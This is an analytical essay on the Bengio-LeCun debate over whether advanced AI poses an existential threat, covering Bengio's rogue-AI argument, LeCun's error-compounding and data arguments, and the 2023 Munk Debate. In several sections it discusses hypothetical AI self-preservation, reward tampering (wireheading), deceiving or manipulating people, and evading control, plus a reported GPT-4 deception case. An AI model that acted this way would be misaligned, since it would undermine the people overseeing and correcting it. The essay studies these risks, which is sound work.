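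Neither was dangerous, because the underlying model wasn't capable enough. But they showed that a chatbot's safety did not depend only on the company that trained it. In the FAQ, Bengio said he was quite confident that people could build a safe superhuman "oracle", a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own. But anyone with access could write a program that asks the oracle how to achieve a dangerous goal and acts on the answers.

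As he read more about AI safety, Bengio came to what he called the "critically important conclusion" that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He explained the difficulty to the Senate by comparing it to writing a contract. A contract cannot list every circumstance, so a party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Similarly, an AI might understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

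Much of this was familiar from the 2019 Facebook thread, where Bengio had partly accepted Russell's case and doubted that people could keep correcting a powerful system's mistakes. He now had some new evidence, such as how quickly users got around ChatGPT's restrictions on racist and violent text. But the main change was his estimate of how long researchers had to solve the problem. Leaving it unsolved had seemed tolerable when he thought they had decades or centuries, but no longer did when he thought they might have five years.

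### The argument for rogue AI

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio set out his reasoning in definitions, hypotheses and claims:

1. **Definition.** A potentially rogue AI is an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity.
2. **Hypothesis.** Human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines.
3. **Hypothesis.** A computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence, because of its technological advantages.
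4. **Definition.** An autonomous, goal-directed entity sets goals of its own, possibly as steps towards goals that people gave it, and acts to achieve them.
5. **Claim.** If both hypotheses are true, someone could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed. Reinforcement learning already produces less capable systems with goals.
6. **Claim.** Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
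7. **Claim.** Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers knew the principles of superintelligence.

Bengio used climate change to illustrate why an AI needs the right goals. If people asked an AI to fix climate change without making clear what counts as harm, it might design a virus that kills much of the population, since people are the main obstacle to fixing the climate.

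The argument doesn't use ChatGPT as a premise. Bengio could have written nearly all of it in 2019, and the chatbot only affected how soon he thought researchers would know the principles. The conclusion is only that somebody *could* build an AI that *could* be catastrophic, so it follows quite easily from the hypotheses. Bengio acknowledged this and went on to describe how such a catastrophe might happen.

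The simplest way a dangerous AI could arise is for someone to build one on purpose. Few people want to kill everyone, and those who do generally lack the means, but a publicly available recipe would give it to them. An army or a company might also build one by accident, if it gave a system more autonomy to beat a rival and the system adopted harmful instrumental goals. Or an AI might learn to tamper with its own reward, and then put protecting its control of that reward ahead of anything its designers wanted. Researchers call this tampering wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its brain until it stops eating. Finally, competition might favour the most autonomous systems over many generations of designs, even if nobody intended this.

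### Would the defenders have advanced AI too?

A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's summary of the post objected that a rogue AI that could overpower the humanity of 2023 might fail against people who had superhuman AI of their own. The commenter said this was the most common objection among the sceptics they had talked to. LeCun held a version of it. He told The Hub that the good people would have more powerful AI because they would be more numerous and better funded.

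A poll in Bengio's FAQ shows how much depends on this. He asked experts to estimate four probabilities, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- *P*ₐ: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford;
- *P*ᵦ: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal;
- *P*꜀: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
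- *P*ᴅ: if either of those things happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then approximately

*P*ₐ × [1 − (1 − *P*ᵦ)(1 − *P*꜀)] × (1 − *P*ᴅ)

Bengio thought it almost certain that someone would misuse such a system or misinstruct it, which puts the middle term close to 1. Suppose *P*ₐ is 50% and the probabilities of misuse and misinstruction are 90% each. The risk is then about 25% if defences work half the time, but about 0.5% if they work 99% of the time. Nearly all of a disagreement about catastrophe could therefore come from different views of how well defences work. The poll also covers only *existing* defences, so it leaves out the future AI defenders on which the objection relies.

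Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bengio agreed that a large and diverse set of safe AIs would help, but he gave two reasons not to rely on them. First, the defenders would have to be able to control their own AI, and nobody knew how to ensure that. Second, he was most worried about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, runs it on the huge computing resources that already exist, and ends up holding "something like dynamite", a system far ahead of every other, including the defenders'.

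Bengio's point about control is the stronger of the two, because a defensive system that nobody can control adds to the danger however fast AI improves. His point about a sudden jump is more speculative, and he conceded that people and institutions would have a chance to adapt if progress was slow enough. Someone who expects gradual progress, as LeCun did, can accept every numbered step of the rogue AI argument and still expect the defenders to keep up.

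Bengio wanted to limit access to superhuman systems until their makers could show the systems were safe. He suggested that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. That is roughly right if dangerous users are rare. If only five people with access would cause a catastrophe, a random cut of that size leaves about a 0.5% chance that any of them still has access. But if there are 5,000 such people, an average of five would still have access, and the risk would barely fall.

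### Prudence under uncertainty

Bengio's case for acting held even if his dates were wrong. In the FAQ he recommended "agnostic prudence" because nobody could rule out superhuman AI within a few years, the possible harm was enormous, and governments take a long time to act. He also thought that uncertain outcomes were not necessarily unlikely, so people should investigate the unclear details of a broadly plausible scenario instead of dismissing it. In April he had given distant risks less weight because they were uncertain, but by June he was giving more weight to how bad they could be.

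Precautions can be dangerous too. The FAQ's sceptic worries that fear of extinction could lead to a government that watches everyone through AI cameras. Bengio shared that worry, and argued in his rogue AI post that such a government would also fail to prevent rogue AI, because it would concentrate on keeping power. He preferred democratic oversight, international agreements and much more safety research. But a general principle of prudence doesn't determine how much freedom or useful technology to give up for a given reduction in risk.

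In his August essay, Bengio used a story from the history of the atomic bomb to argue that caution means different things in science and in decision-making. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, tells the story in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. Early in 1939 he suspected that splitting uranium would release neutrons, which could set off a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. Enrico Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

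Bengio is right that a scientist can reasonably refuse to announce something that is 90% likely to be false, while a government would be reckless to ignore a 10% chance of disaster. But Szilard could test his suspicion. He borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and in March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. There is no comparably safe way to test whether people can control a machine smarter than they are.

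As a precaution, Szilard wanted to keep the discovery secret from Germany, but he did not want to slow the research down. That July he asked the US Navy for money to experiment faster, and he drafted the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. Bengio cited Szilard's example to argue for caution, but an AI company that fears a rival could as easily cite it to justify racing ahead.

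## Why did the same systems leave LeCun unconvinced?

LeCun told The Hub in June 2023 that ChatGPT had surprised the public more than it had surprised researchers. He said the public notices progress when a company releases a product, whereas people in the field had been surprised "two or three years ago". By then they had seen what transformers could do when trained to predict the next word. He conceded only that very large models had some properties that were "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising".

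In a March 2024 interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast), LeCun dated his earlier surprise to about the time of GPT-2, when researchers found that models trained only to produce the next word understood more about language as they grew. In a 2026 conversation with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said he was surprised that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text. He says he had got over the surprise by November 2022, but he does not claim to have foreseen large language models.

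LeCun's familiarity with earlier models can't fully explain why he and Bengio reacted differently, because Bengio knew those models too. Bengio and his colleagues were citing GPT-3 in 2021, and ChatGPT still surprised him.

### Text as the easy case

LeCun had spent about ten years trying to get the same method, self-supervised learning, to work on video. In self-supervised learning, a network learns by predicting a hidden part of its data. He hoped that predicting what happens next in a video would force a network to learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called most of this work a complete failure. Networks trained to fill in missing patches of an image learned features that were worse for recognising objects than those the same kind of network learned from labelled pictures.

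LeCun had more success with networks that predict an abstract summary of the missing part and ignore details such as the texture of a carpet. He calls this design joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) and prefers it for building world models.

When prediction worked with words, LeCun saw it as a success for a method he had long promoted, but also as a sign that words are unusually easy to predict, a point from his 2022 paper. "Language is simple," he said in a July 2025 discussion (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). After ten years of failure with video, he had little reason to expect the physical world to be as easy to predict.

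Fridman objected that anyone who had applied LeCun's reasoning a few years earlier would have expected language models to fail, and asked why it should be trusted now. LeCun answered that people are "fooled by their fluency" into assuming that a system that handles language well has all the other features of human intelligence. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't address the reasoning's track record. If a researcher's account of the limits of prediction gave no hint of what prediction was about to achieve, we should have less confidence in the limits it describes now.

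### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's best-known technical argument concerns the way an autoregressive model writes. All possible answers to a question form a tree, and each token the model produces chooses a branch. Only part of the tree contains correct answers. If each token has a probability *e* of leaving that part, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Chance of error per token | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Length at which half the answers are correct |
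|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 tokens |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 tokens |

In a March 2024 lecture at Harvard, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed" and that only a major redesign would fix them. He had made the same argument in a thread on X, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. He acknowledged there that training can reduce *e*, but said it cannot eliminate the problem entirely.

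Making *e* smaller helps a great deal, however. Each tenfold cut makes the feasible answer about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula and draw a nearly opposite moral from it. The longest task that a model completes with success rate *s* is about

*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln(1 − *e*)

so an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, makes tasks ten times as long feasible. LeCun's formula would limit what these models can usefully do only if *e* could not fall below some level, and he gave no figure for such a level.

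The formula also needs strong assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the chance of error is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". His Harvard slide didn't mention this assumption, but by September 2025 the version in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025) included the words "assuming independence of errors".

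It is possible to drop independence and keep an exact formula. Let *e*ₜ be the chance that token *t* leaves the correct part of the tree, given that every token before it stayed inside. Then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₙ)

This product shrinks exponentially if the *e*ₜ stay above some fixed positive level, but it can level off well above zero if they fall quickly because the early tokens determine most of what must follow. A mistake counts as leaving the tree only if nothing the model writes later can correct it. A model that adds two numbers wrongly and then corrects the sum can still reach the right answer, so *e* may be much lower than the rate of visible mistakes. A commenter in the forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* made a related point, that text can drift away from a model's training data without becoming false or incoherent.

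### How do real models fail?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a study in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. These "key" tokens include factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic, while grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. They therefore use two error rates, with *k* standing for the number of key tokens:

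P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, each has a 1% chance of error, and the model never gets the others wrong. The answer is then correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% on LeCun's version. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, a 10,000-token answer has 900 of them and is correct only about 0.01% of the time. The decay is slower but still exponential, unless the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, since even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of decisions, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the parts of the formula together.

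Miranda focuses on recovery instead, and proposes a model in which a system moves between two states, on track and off track. If the system has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and a 10% chance of getting back, it will be on track about 91% of the time however long it runs. Miranda suggests testing whether this model describes real systems better than LeCun's formula does, especially systems paired with a program that checks each step of a proof, but reports no results.

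Sinha and colleagues did run an experiment. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had more than a 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns.

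The errors weren't independent. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own, and larger models were no less prone to this. In that respect LeCun had overestimated them. But earlier mistakes did not have this effect on "thinking" models, which write out their working before they answer. These models could also complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four when it had to answer directly, while R1, its thinking version, completed more than 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 more than 2,100.

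These results also bear on LeCun's complaint that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. A yes-or-no answer to a very difficult problem gets no more computation than one to an easy problem. A model that writes out its working uses more because it produces more tokens. In the July 2025 discussion, which Digital Watch transcribed, LeCun told the moderator, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, that people mostly reason in their heads with an abstract model of the situation and need to write things down only for mathematics and perhaps coding. He may be right about people, but a machine could still reason well by writing everything down.

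Repeated attempts can reduce errors further. If a model gets a step wrong 1% of the time, and its attempts fail independently, a majority of three attempts will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that voted on each step to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. By LeCun's formula, even a model that erred once in a million moves would have had only about a 35% chance of finishing without an error. Voting suits such puzzles because they break into small steps with clear right answers. It helps much less when the model lacks a fact it needs, because every attempt then tends to fail in the same way.

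LeCun can accept all of this and say that such systems are no longer what he was criticising. He told Manyika that systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs". This is consistent with his 2022 paper, where he called for machines that search for good answers. But Bengio was worried about whatever AI companies would build next, whether or not it was a pure LLM. If companies can avoid most of the accumulated error by adding written working, voting and checking to a language model, an argument against pure LLMs is weak evidence about how soon human-level AI will arrive.

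When Fridman asked whether a model might tend toward the truth because most of its training text is presumably true, LeCun switched arguments. He said developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people are likely to ask, but the number of remaining questions is enormous, and a model that seems clever can produce nonsense when a few words of a question are in another language. He was still making this argument in 2026. It doesn't rely on the formula, but on how well models handle unfamiliar inputs, which was also an old concern of Bengio's.

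LeCun's examples of what AI could not do changed as well. In March 2024 he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things LLMs were not good at. In his September 2025 slides he mentioned AI systems that "do math problems, prove theorems", and then asked where his self-driving car and domestic robot were.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun thinks AI lacks these skills partly because it has learned mostly from text, and he supports this by comparing the data in a model's training text with what a young child takes in through the eyes. In March 2024 he estimated that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years, and that the optic nerves have 2 million fibres carrying about 10 bytes per second each:

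16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The text came to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Yet by LeCun's count, a four-year-old had seen 50 times as much data. Eighteen months later, he presented the comparison again with different figures.

| | LeCun, March 2024 | LeCun, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
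| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Bytes of text | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes per second, per nerve fibre | about 10 | about 1 |
| Bytes seen by age four | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vision compared with text | about 55 times | about 1.2 times |

The child's lead over the models in data had nearly vanished, partly because models were training on more text but mostly because LeCun had cut his estimate of the data each nerve fibre carries by a factor of ten. He drew the same conclusion from both versions of the comparison, so the ratio can't have been very important to his argument.

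Counting raw bytes is a poor way to compare sight with text. A child looking at a wall for a minute receives over a hundred million bytes, even on the lower estimate, and nearly all of them repeat what came before. Text repeats itself much less, and Fridman objected that people have already compressed a lot of what they know into it. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a report on a talk LeCun gave in July 2026, describes what the child sees as redundant but dense with information about how the world works. Children born blind also learn how objects behave, without any visual data. LeCun can reply that they have touch, which he says carries about as much data as sight.

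His own group's work suggests that the amount of data is not the main obstacle. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that V-JEPA 2, a model built on LeCun's design, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and put down objects in laboratories it had never seen. A four-year-old can do far more after watching far less, which supports LeCun's view that machines need a better way of learning.

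A better version of LeCun's argument is about what text leaves out. Fridman suggested that a model could work out gravity by reading enough jokes about people knocking over cups. LeCun repeated his 2022 point that much of this knowledge is never written down, because people don't need to tell each other what everyone already knows. He accepted that an LLM with the right training could plan a trip from New York to Paris, but only down to the level that words can describe, which excludes how to stand up from a chair.

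Counting bytes won't settle whether Fridman or LeCun is right. Even if LeCun is right, a program can write software or spread disinformation without knowing how to stand up. His argument is a good reason to doubt that language models will match people at everything, but it is less reassuring about the dangers Bengio had in mind.

### Did LeCun's own timeline move?

Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who argued against LeCun at the Munk Debate in June 2023, thought he was closer to them on how soon AI could become smarter than people than his reputation suggested. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, told The Hub that he thought LeCun had "shortened his timelines a bit", but added that LeCun should speak for himself. Bengio named LeCun among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could come in just a few years. Neither quoted a date from him.

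| Date | What LeCun said about timing |
|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Training world models is arguably the main obstacle to real progress over the next decades |
| June 2023 | Existing systems lack essential components; he gives no date for human-level AI |
| March 2024 | Getting all the necessary parts to work together will take "at least a decade and probably much more" |
| July 2025 | Human-level AI may come within a decade; even being on a good path to it will take at least five years, and probably longer |
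| Early 2026 | The field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs"; he gives no date |

LeCun's 2022 remark is too vague to show whether ChatGPT changed his mind, because he was talking about how hard one problem would be and didn't say when anyone would solve it. His tone became a little more optimistic between March 2024 and July 2025, from "at least a decade" to "possibly within the next decade". Taken literally, though, both statements allow for human-level AI in 2034 or 2035. Digital Watch summarised his 2025 view as human-level AI within 5 to 10 years, which is more optimistic than what he said. Five years was the shortest time he could imagine for getting onto the right path, and he expected it to take longer.

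Tegmark may well have been right that LeCun moved a bit, but LeCun showed no sign of a change like Bengio's. He was much more consistent about how human-level AI would arrive. In June 2023 he bet that autoregressive models would disappear within five years, and in May 2025 he was still saying that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI. Bengio had come to believe that existing methods might be most of the way to human-level AI, so a better chatbot made him expect it sooner. It didn't have that effect on LeCun, who thought those methods were on the wrong path.

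### The same evidence in two calculations

A calculation like the earlier one shows how far apart this could put two researchers who start with the same estimate. The numbers are again invented for illustration and are not Bengio's or LeCun's. Both researchers start with a 10% probability that human-level AI is near, and P(chatbot | near) is the probability of seeing a fluent chatbot if it is. The last column is the probability that both human-level AI is near and such a chatbot appears, divided by the total probability that such a chatbot appears.

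| What the researcher thinks | P(chatbot \| near) | P(chatbot \| far) | New probability that human-level AI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot this good is unlikely unless human-level AI is near | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 47% |
| A chatbot this good is likely either way | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.63) ≈ 11% |

They agree about what to expect if human-level AI is near, and disagree only about how likely such a chatbot would be if human-level AI were still far away. LeCun's view that text is easy to predict is a reason to set this probability high, and Bengio's old belief that System 2 needed new ideas is a reason to set it low. Nobody can measure this probability, because there is only one history to observe, yet raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the answer from 47% to 23%.

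Other evidence could still change the estimate of the researcher at 11%. Suppose a household robot learns to clear a table after watching someone do it once. The researcher gives this a probability of 0.5 if human-level AI is near and 0.05 if it is far away, so the estimate rises from 11% to 56%.

In his August 2023 essay, Bengio asked how generally rational colleagues who shared humanist values could disagree so strongly, and he called for more humility. Their disagreement can be compared to that between machine learning models fitted to the same data, which tend to agree where data is plentiful but can differ widely where it is scarce. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 4 fit both a rule that doubles each number and a rule that increases the gap by one each time, but the tenth number is 512 under the first rule and 46 under the second. LeCun told The Hub that growth in computing would stay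 exponential until it reached physical limits and then level off. He didn't know when that would happen, and said the exponential growth had already lasted longer than expected.

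## What did they argue at the Munk Debate, and what did the vote show?

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and LeCun debated before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute.

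Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements followed. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand for The Hub, where they made many of the same arguments. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary of the recording, is a rough guide to what they said on stage, but it often omits the speaker's name.

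### Would good people have better AI?

Bengio mainly argued that people could misuse AI. He told The Hub that once many people can easily get AI smarter than themselves, it is "almost certain" that some will give it instructions that could lead to a major catastrophe, out of malice or misunderstanding. Global News reported that he said on stage that lots of people believe conspiracy theories and that some people "will do things that can be very harmful".

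LeCun answered that there are many more good guys, "who can use the same, more powerful AI". As an example, he told The Hub that social media companies already rely heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech, so in that case AI is the solution and not the problem.

The defenders may well get better AI because they have more people and money, but that may not be enough if attacking is easier than defending. When this objection came up on stage, the answer was that there is no reason to believe the attacker always has the advantage with AI. That may be true, but LeCun needed a reason to think the defenders would reliably win.

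Social media is also an easy case for defenders. A service that misses 1% of hate speech is far better than one that removes none. But if defenders miss 1% of attempts to cause a global catastrophe, they have a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 attempts. LeCun uses the same arithmetic against language models, and it has a similar weakness here, because it assumes that the attempts are independent and that defenders learn nothing from the early ones.

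Mitchell pointed out that information on making weapons is already online, and argued that a group trying to destroy humanity would have to get past society's many layers of protection, with or without AI. She told The Hub that misuse was the only plausible route to an existential threat, but she didn't believe AI would give people a new and incredibly powerful way to destroy humanity.

The debaters also discussed how much harm would count as existential. Griffiths used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which an attack that killed 1% of humanity would be a horrifying catastrophe but probably not an existential one. Bengio's misuse argument therefore supports the motion only if AI also makes attacks much larger or defences much weaker. Bengio thought AI smarter than people could do both.

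### Should anyone be able to download it?

In his opening statement, LeCun argued for open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. He compared them to Wikipedia, where millions of people contribute knowledge and check each other's work. He thought people would trust AI developed this way, and he predicted "a renaissance".

The reply was again about misuse: once a powerful model is open, somebody will probably use it to do harm. Video Highlight's summary doesn't include a direct answer to the Wikipedia comparison. The comparison holds up well on trust, since outsiders can examine an open model for faults and biases. It is much weaker on safety, because Wikipedia's editors can undo vandalism for every reader at once, while a developer can't recall a model that people have already copied.

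LeCun's support for open models also makes his argument about good people harder to defend. If the most powerful models are open, attackers can have them too, so defenders would need some other advantage, such as more computing power, more people or private improvements to the models. LeCun did expect defenders to have more people and money, so his two positions are compatible, but openness would remove their simplest advantage, exclusive access to the most powerful models.

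### Would a machine want to survive?

Before the debate, LeCun told The Hub that Bengio was more concerned about immediate threats than about a superintelligent system taking over the world. Bengio did put misuse first, but he also argued that a machine could become dangerous without a malicious user.

When Griffiths asked why an AI would want to harm anyone, Bengio answered that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself, the argument about instrumental goals from the 2019 thread. He added that such a system might then try to control people by pleasing or fooling them.

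LeCun replied with his 2019 argument that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. He told The Hub that engineers would build machines to be subservient, with no desire to dominate. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence itself produces ambition, but Bengio had argued that the danger comes from having a goal, as Russell had with his coffee robot example.

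They also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that AI is not a product of evolution. LeCun found this reassuring, but Bengio told The Hub that evolution had also given people guardrails, and that engineers might reproduce our intellectual abilities without all of those guardrails. Both can be right, since a machine could lack both ambition and compassion.

LeCun proposed to build in the guardrails with objective-driven AI, in which a system plans its actions to satisfy objectives and safety constraints that its designers choose. On stage he said that designers could hardwire emotions such as empathy. His proposal answers Bengio's argument, because a machine that must obey its safety constraints would preserve itself only in ways they allow. But the proposal depends on designers choosing the right constraints and on the machine following them.

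In his interview, LeCun called the idea a potential solution but acknowledged that nobody had built it: "So we don't know if it works." A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." An untested design is a reason for hope, but it isn't enough to show that the danger is negligible.

LeCun also agreed with Bengio more than his public reputation suggests. He told The Hub that autoregressive language models are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaling them up produced human-level AI, though he did not think it would. Someone who accepts both LeCun's judgement about safety and Bengio's view that existing methods might be most of the way to human-level AI has good reason to be alarmed.

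Mitchell objected that existing systems have no desires or goals. The reply on stage was that people can give a chatbot a goal, as Auto-GPT's users did, and that its subgoals might then include deceiving people. Mitchell thought claims about deceptive AI often left out how much people had prompted the behaviour. She had looked into a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being visually impaired. By her account in The Hub, GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even access the web, and a person typed everything in and suggested TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

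Her correction weakens one piece of evidence that AI systems were already deceiving people on their own. Bengio's argument didn't depend on that evidence, because it was about more capable systems that nobody had yet built or tested. He told The Hub that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself.

### Can engineers make AI safe as they made jets safe?

LeCun mainly argued that AI safety is "just another engineering problem". He told The Hub that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, because nobody had yet invented a suitable design.

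On stage, LeCun said engineers would start by building a system about as smart as a mouse, make sure it behaved properly, and only then make it smarter. He told The Hub that the early versions would run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, where people could switch them off. He dismissed as science fiction the idea that someone would turn on a machine and find it instantly far beyond human intelligence.

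Tegmark had attacked this approach in his opening statement, after reading a tweet in which LeCun proposed making AI safe through repeated refinement. Tegmark said that might work for less powerful technologies but not for superhuman AI. Aircraft engineers could learn from crashes because no crash could kill everyone, but a serious failure of superhuman AI might leave no one alive to correct it.

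LeCun's mouse-level machine is meant to avoid this problem by letting engineers make their mistakes while the machine is still weak. This approach works only if tests on a weak machine show how a stronger one will behave. A system as smart as a mouse may let people switch it off because it doesn't understand what the switch does. Small steps would help, since each machine would be only slightly more capable than the last one tested, but engineers would still have to notice a new kind of failure before it became dangerous.

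Bengio told The Hub that AI differs from all previous technologies because those couldn't think for themselves and were "by construction, subservient to humanity". A jet engine may be hard to repair, but it won't try to stop anyone from repairing it. LeCun could reply that AI will also be subservient by construction if engineers build it properly. The turbojet comparison is therefore reassuring only if LeCun's safety design would work, so it isn't independent evidence that the design would work.

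### Would companies stop if they couldn't make it safe?

LeCun told The Hub that if engineers couldn't make AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". He argued that people don't want dangerous products, so nobody without bad intentions has a reason to make them. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people took seriously in the 1950s. The US government funded a rocket programme, Project Orion, but he said it ended because spreading nuclear material around was too dangerous.

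Orion also supports Bengio's side. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space helped end the project, so engineers didn't simply decide among themselves to stop.

Bengio answered with the example of fossil fuel companies that hid the damage their products did. He said that companies' aims can differ from society's needs, and that governments should reduce the gap. Krueger, an AI researcher commenting on an analysis of the debate, similarly argued that protection from extinction is a common good, so companies can be expected to provide too little of it.

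Suppose a precaution would cost a company $1 billion and prevent $100 billion of expected harm, of which the company would suffer only 0.5%. The precaution would be well worth it for the world, but the company would spend $1 billion to save itself $500 million. Jets are different because passengers bear much of the risk and can refuse to fly with an airline whose planes crash. People who never use a company's AI can't protect themselves from it this way.

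LeCun did accept safety testing and certification for AI products, and mentioned the rules for automated driving systems. The other side wanted AI to follow the rule for new medicines, under which a company must prove that a product is safe before selling it. The two positions are closer than they might seem from the argument about incentives, but testing a product before sale doesn't prevent an accident during development.

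### What probabilities did they give?

In his rebuttal, LeCun said that nobody could disprove the science fiction scenarios but that the risk was negligible. The debaters compared this to the claim that a teapot is flying between Jupiter and Saturn, which nobody can disprove either. Bengio replied that there is no evidence for the teapot but clear evidence that AI systems have been getting more intelligent. That is a fair answer to the claim that superhuman AI is pure fantasy, but it doesn't show that people would lose control of it.

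In his summary of the debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), the novelist Karl von Wendt wrote that LeCun thought AI was about as likely to wipe out humanity as an asteroid was. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million. With about 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 80 expected deaths, while a 1% risk amounts to 80 million.

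Von Wendt originally gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure was the probability of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

If superhuman AI has a 30% chance of arriving and would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 3%. Bengio's figure covers only the chance that it arrives, and it was a rough count of other people's opinions.

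LeCun and Mitchell agreed that the overall risk was tiny but gave different reasons. Mitchell didn't think AI would come close to matching people in the foreseeable future. LeCun thought AI still lacked important elements but would eventually surpass people, so he needed to argue that people could control it.

Mitchell also called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but lacks a common-sense understanding of them. She argued that a machine asked to fix climate change would know its users didn't want it to kill everyone. The reply was that more intelligence doesn't make a machine care about people. LeCun's own design is based on much the same assumption, because engineers would hardwire empathy into the machine instead of waiting for intelligence to produce it.

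### Is it still a threat if people will deal with it?

Bengio pointed out that LeCun was proposing solutions to a safety problem, which implied there was a problem to solve. LeCun thought engineers would solve it as a normal part of building AI, so it posed no existential threat. Bengio thought people had to recognise the threat to do enough about it.

In his closing statement, LeCun mentioned the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail in 2000 because many stored the year as two digits. He meant it, like his other examples, to show that people find countermeasures to new dangers. But it could support either side, because although the bug did little damage, someone in charge of a bank's computers in 1997 had to treat it as a serious threat to keep the damage small.

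In the motion, "poses a threat" could mean the danger before or after people's efforts to prevent it. If it meant before, LeCun's safety design was almost an argument for the motion, since a harmless machine wouldn't need safety constraints. If it meant after, he could accept most of Bengio's description of the danger and still vote no, provided he was right that the efforts would succeed.

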